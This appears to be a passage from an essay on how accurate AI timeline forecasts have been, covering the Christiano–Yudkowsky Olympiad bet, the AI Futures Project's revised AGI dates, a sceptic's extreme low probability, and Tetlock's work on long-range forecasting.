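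Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky, who are well known for disagreeing about AI, had also forecast the Olympiad result. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly and Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps, so they had looked for a question on which their forecasts would differ. In February 2022 Christiano recorded that he put the chance of an AI winning gold at one of the contests up to 2025 at no more than 8%, and that Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

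Both men had considered a gold medal unlikely, but the result favours Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1. A reader who had thought the two equally reliable on such questions should now give about a 67% chance that Yudkowsky is the more reliable, which is a small change after more than three years of waiting. Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem, usually the sixth, and the 2025 models failed to solve it.

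### Forecasts since 2025

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. By the end of the year, the group's new model put automated coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

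The dates soon moved earlier again. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they felt somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later, they changed their forecasts much more. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. All of them now expect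 an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

One outcome that a forecaster gave a 4% chance doesn't prove the forecaster overconfident, and METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. At the low end, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, which is far less remarkable. People who respond to evidence can also be expected to make large revisions in both directions. But a forecast that has moved by years in each direction within twelve months will probably move again, and readers using the latest date have reason to allow for that.

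Other informed people gave very different numbers. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. In October 2025 one sceptic gave AGI less than a 0.1% chance within seven years, arguing that language models mostly memorise and cope badly with anything new, and that their benchmarks leave out what is hard to grade automatically. The sceptic concluded that AGI would need a new approach, which would take longer than seven years to develop. The sceptic also pointed to failed forecasts, such as Geoffrey Hinton's in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within about five years, and to an experiment in which programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools.

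One researcher shared the sceptic's doubts about language models but disagreed with the conclusion. The researcher replied that nobody in 2018 would have believed a description of the models of 2025, which grew from a few obscure papers in seven years. The sceptic answered that those seven years had not produced AGI. That is a fair reason to think a new approach would probably take longer than seven years, but it doesn't come close to justifying a probability of 0.1%.

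Later results have also weakened some of the sceptic's evidence. In the same discussion, the sceptic agreed that a model would have had a novel idea if it could read the mathematical literature and produce new proofs. Cotra noted in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems by the middle of that year. The sceptic's definition of AGI also requires learning from as few examples as people need, and new proofs don't show that a model can do this.

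Such an extreme probability carries a large risk for little gain. Suppose the sceptic says 0.1% and someone else says 10%. If AGI arrives within the seven years, the evidence favours the 10% forecast by 100 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic's forecast by only 0.999 to 0.9, or about 1.1 to 1.

### From short questions to long ones

The people who forecast next year's events best may not be the best guides to the next 50 years, as Tetlock's study of nuclear war forecasts shows. In 1997 nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 5% to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and generalists gave 13%. No such attack came, so the specialists scored better. If one had come, they would have scored worse, with an average error of 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that whenever top forecasters think a disaster less likely than other people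 do, they will score worse than those people if it happens. For the next 100 years the two groups gave almost the same probability, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had scored better would have made little difference to the long-range estimate.

Follow-up work on the 2022 tournament found no clear link between accuracy on the resolved questions and views about the risk of extinction. The two kinds of question require different knowledge. Someone can forecast next year's benchmark scores by extending a trend, but the date of AGI depends on whether the trend continues, and its dangers depend on how people and machines behave afterwards. Forecasters also get no feedback on the long-range questions. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* compares the tournament's long-range answers to opinion polls. The comparison is fair if it means that nobody has tested forecasters' skill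 at answering such questions.

AI forecasts have missed in both directions, so a reader can't correct them by always adjusting the same way. Simon and the Dartmouth group expected too much too soon, while Cotra in 2020 and the tournament's participants in 2022 expected too little. A reader who lowered the later forecasts because the early ones had been too optimistic would have made them less accurate. Cotra's predictions for 2025 missed in both directions at once. They were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue, according to Planned Obsolescence. She made her next set in January 2026, and within two months it looked too cautious about software.

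Averaging many forecasts removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most people share. It helped in Tetlock's study, especially over 25 years. In 2022 superforecasters and experts disagreed about AI by a factor of two to four, but both groups gave all four results in the table a probability below 50%. A planner who treated the gap between the groups as the full range of uncertainty would have prepared for too little.
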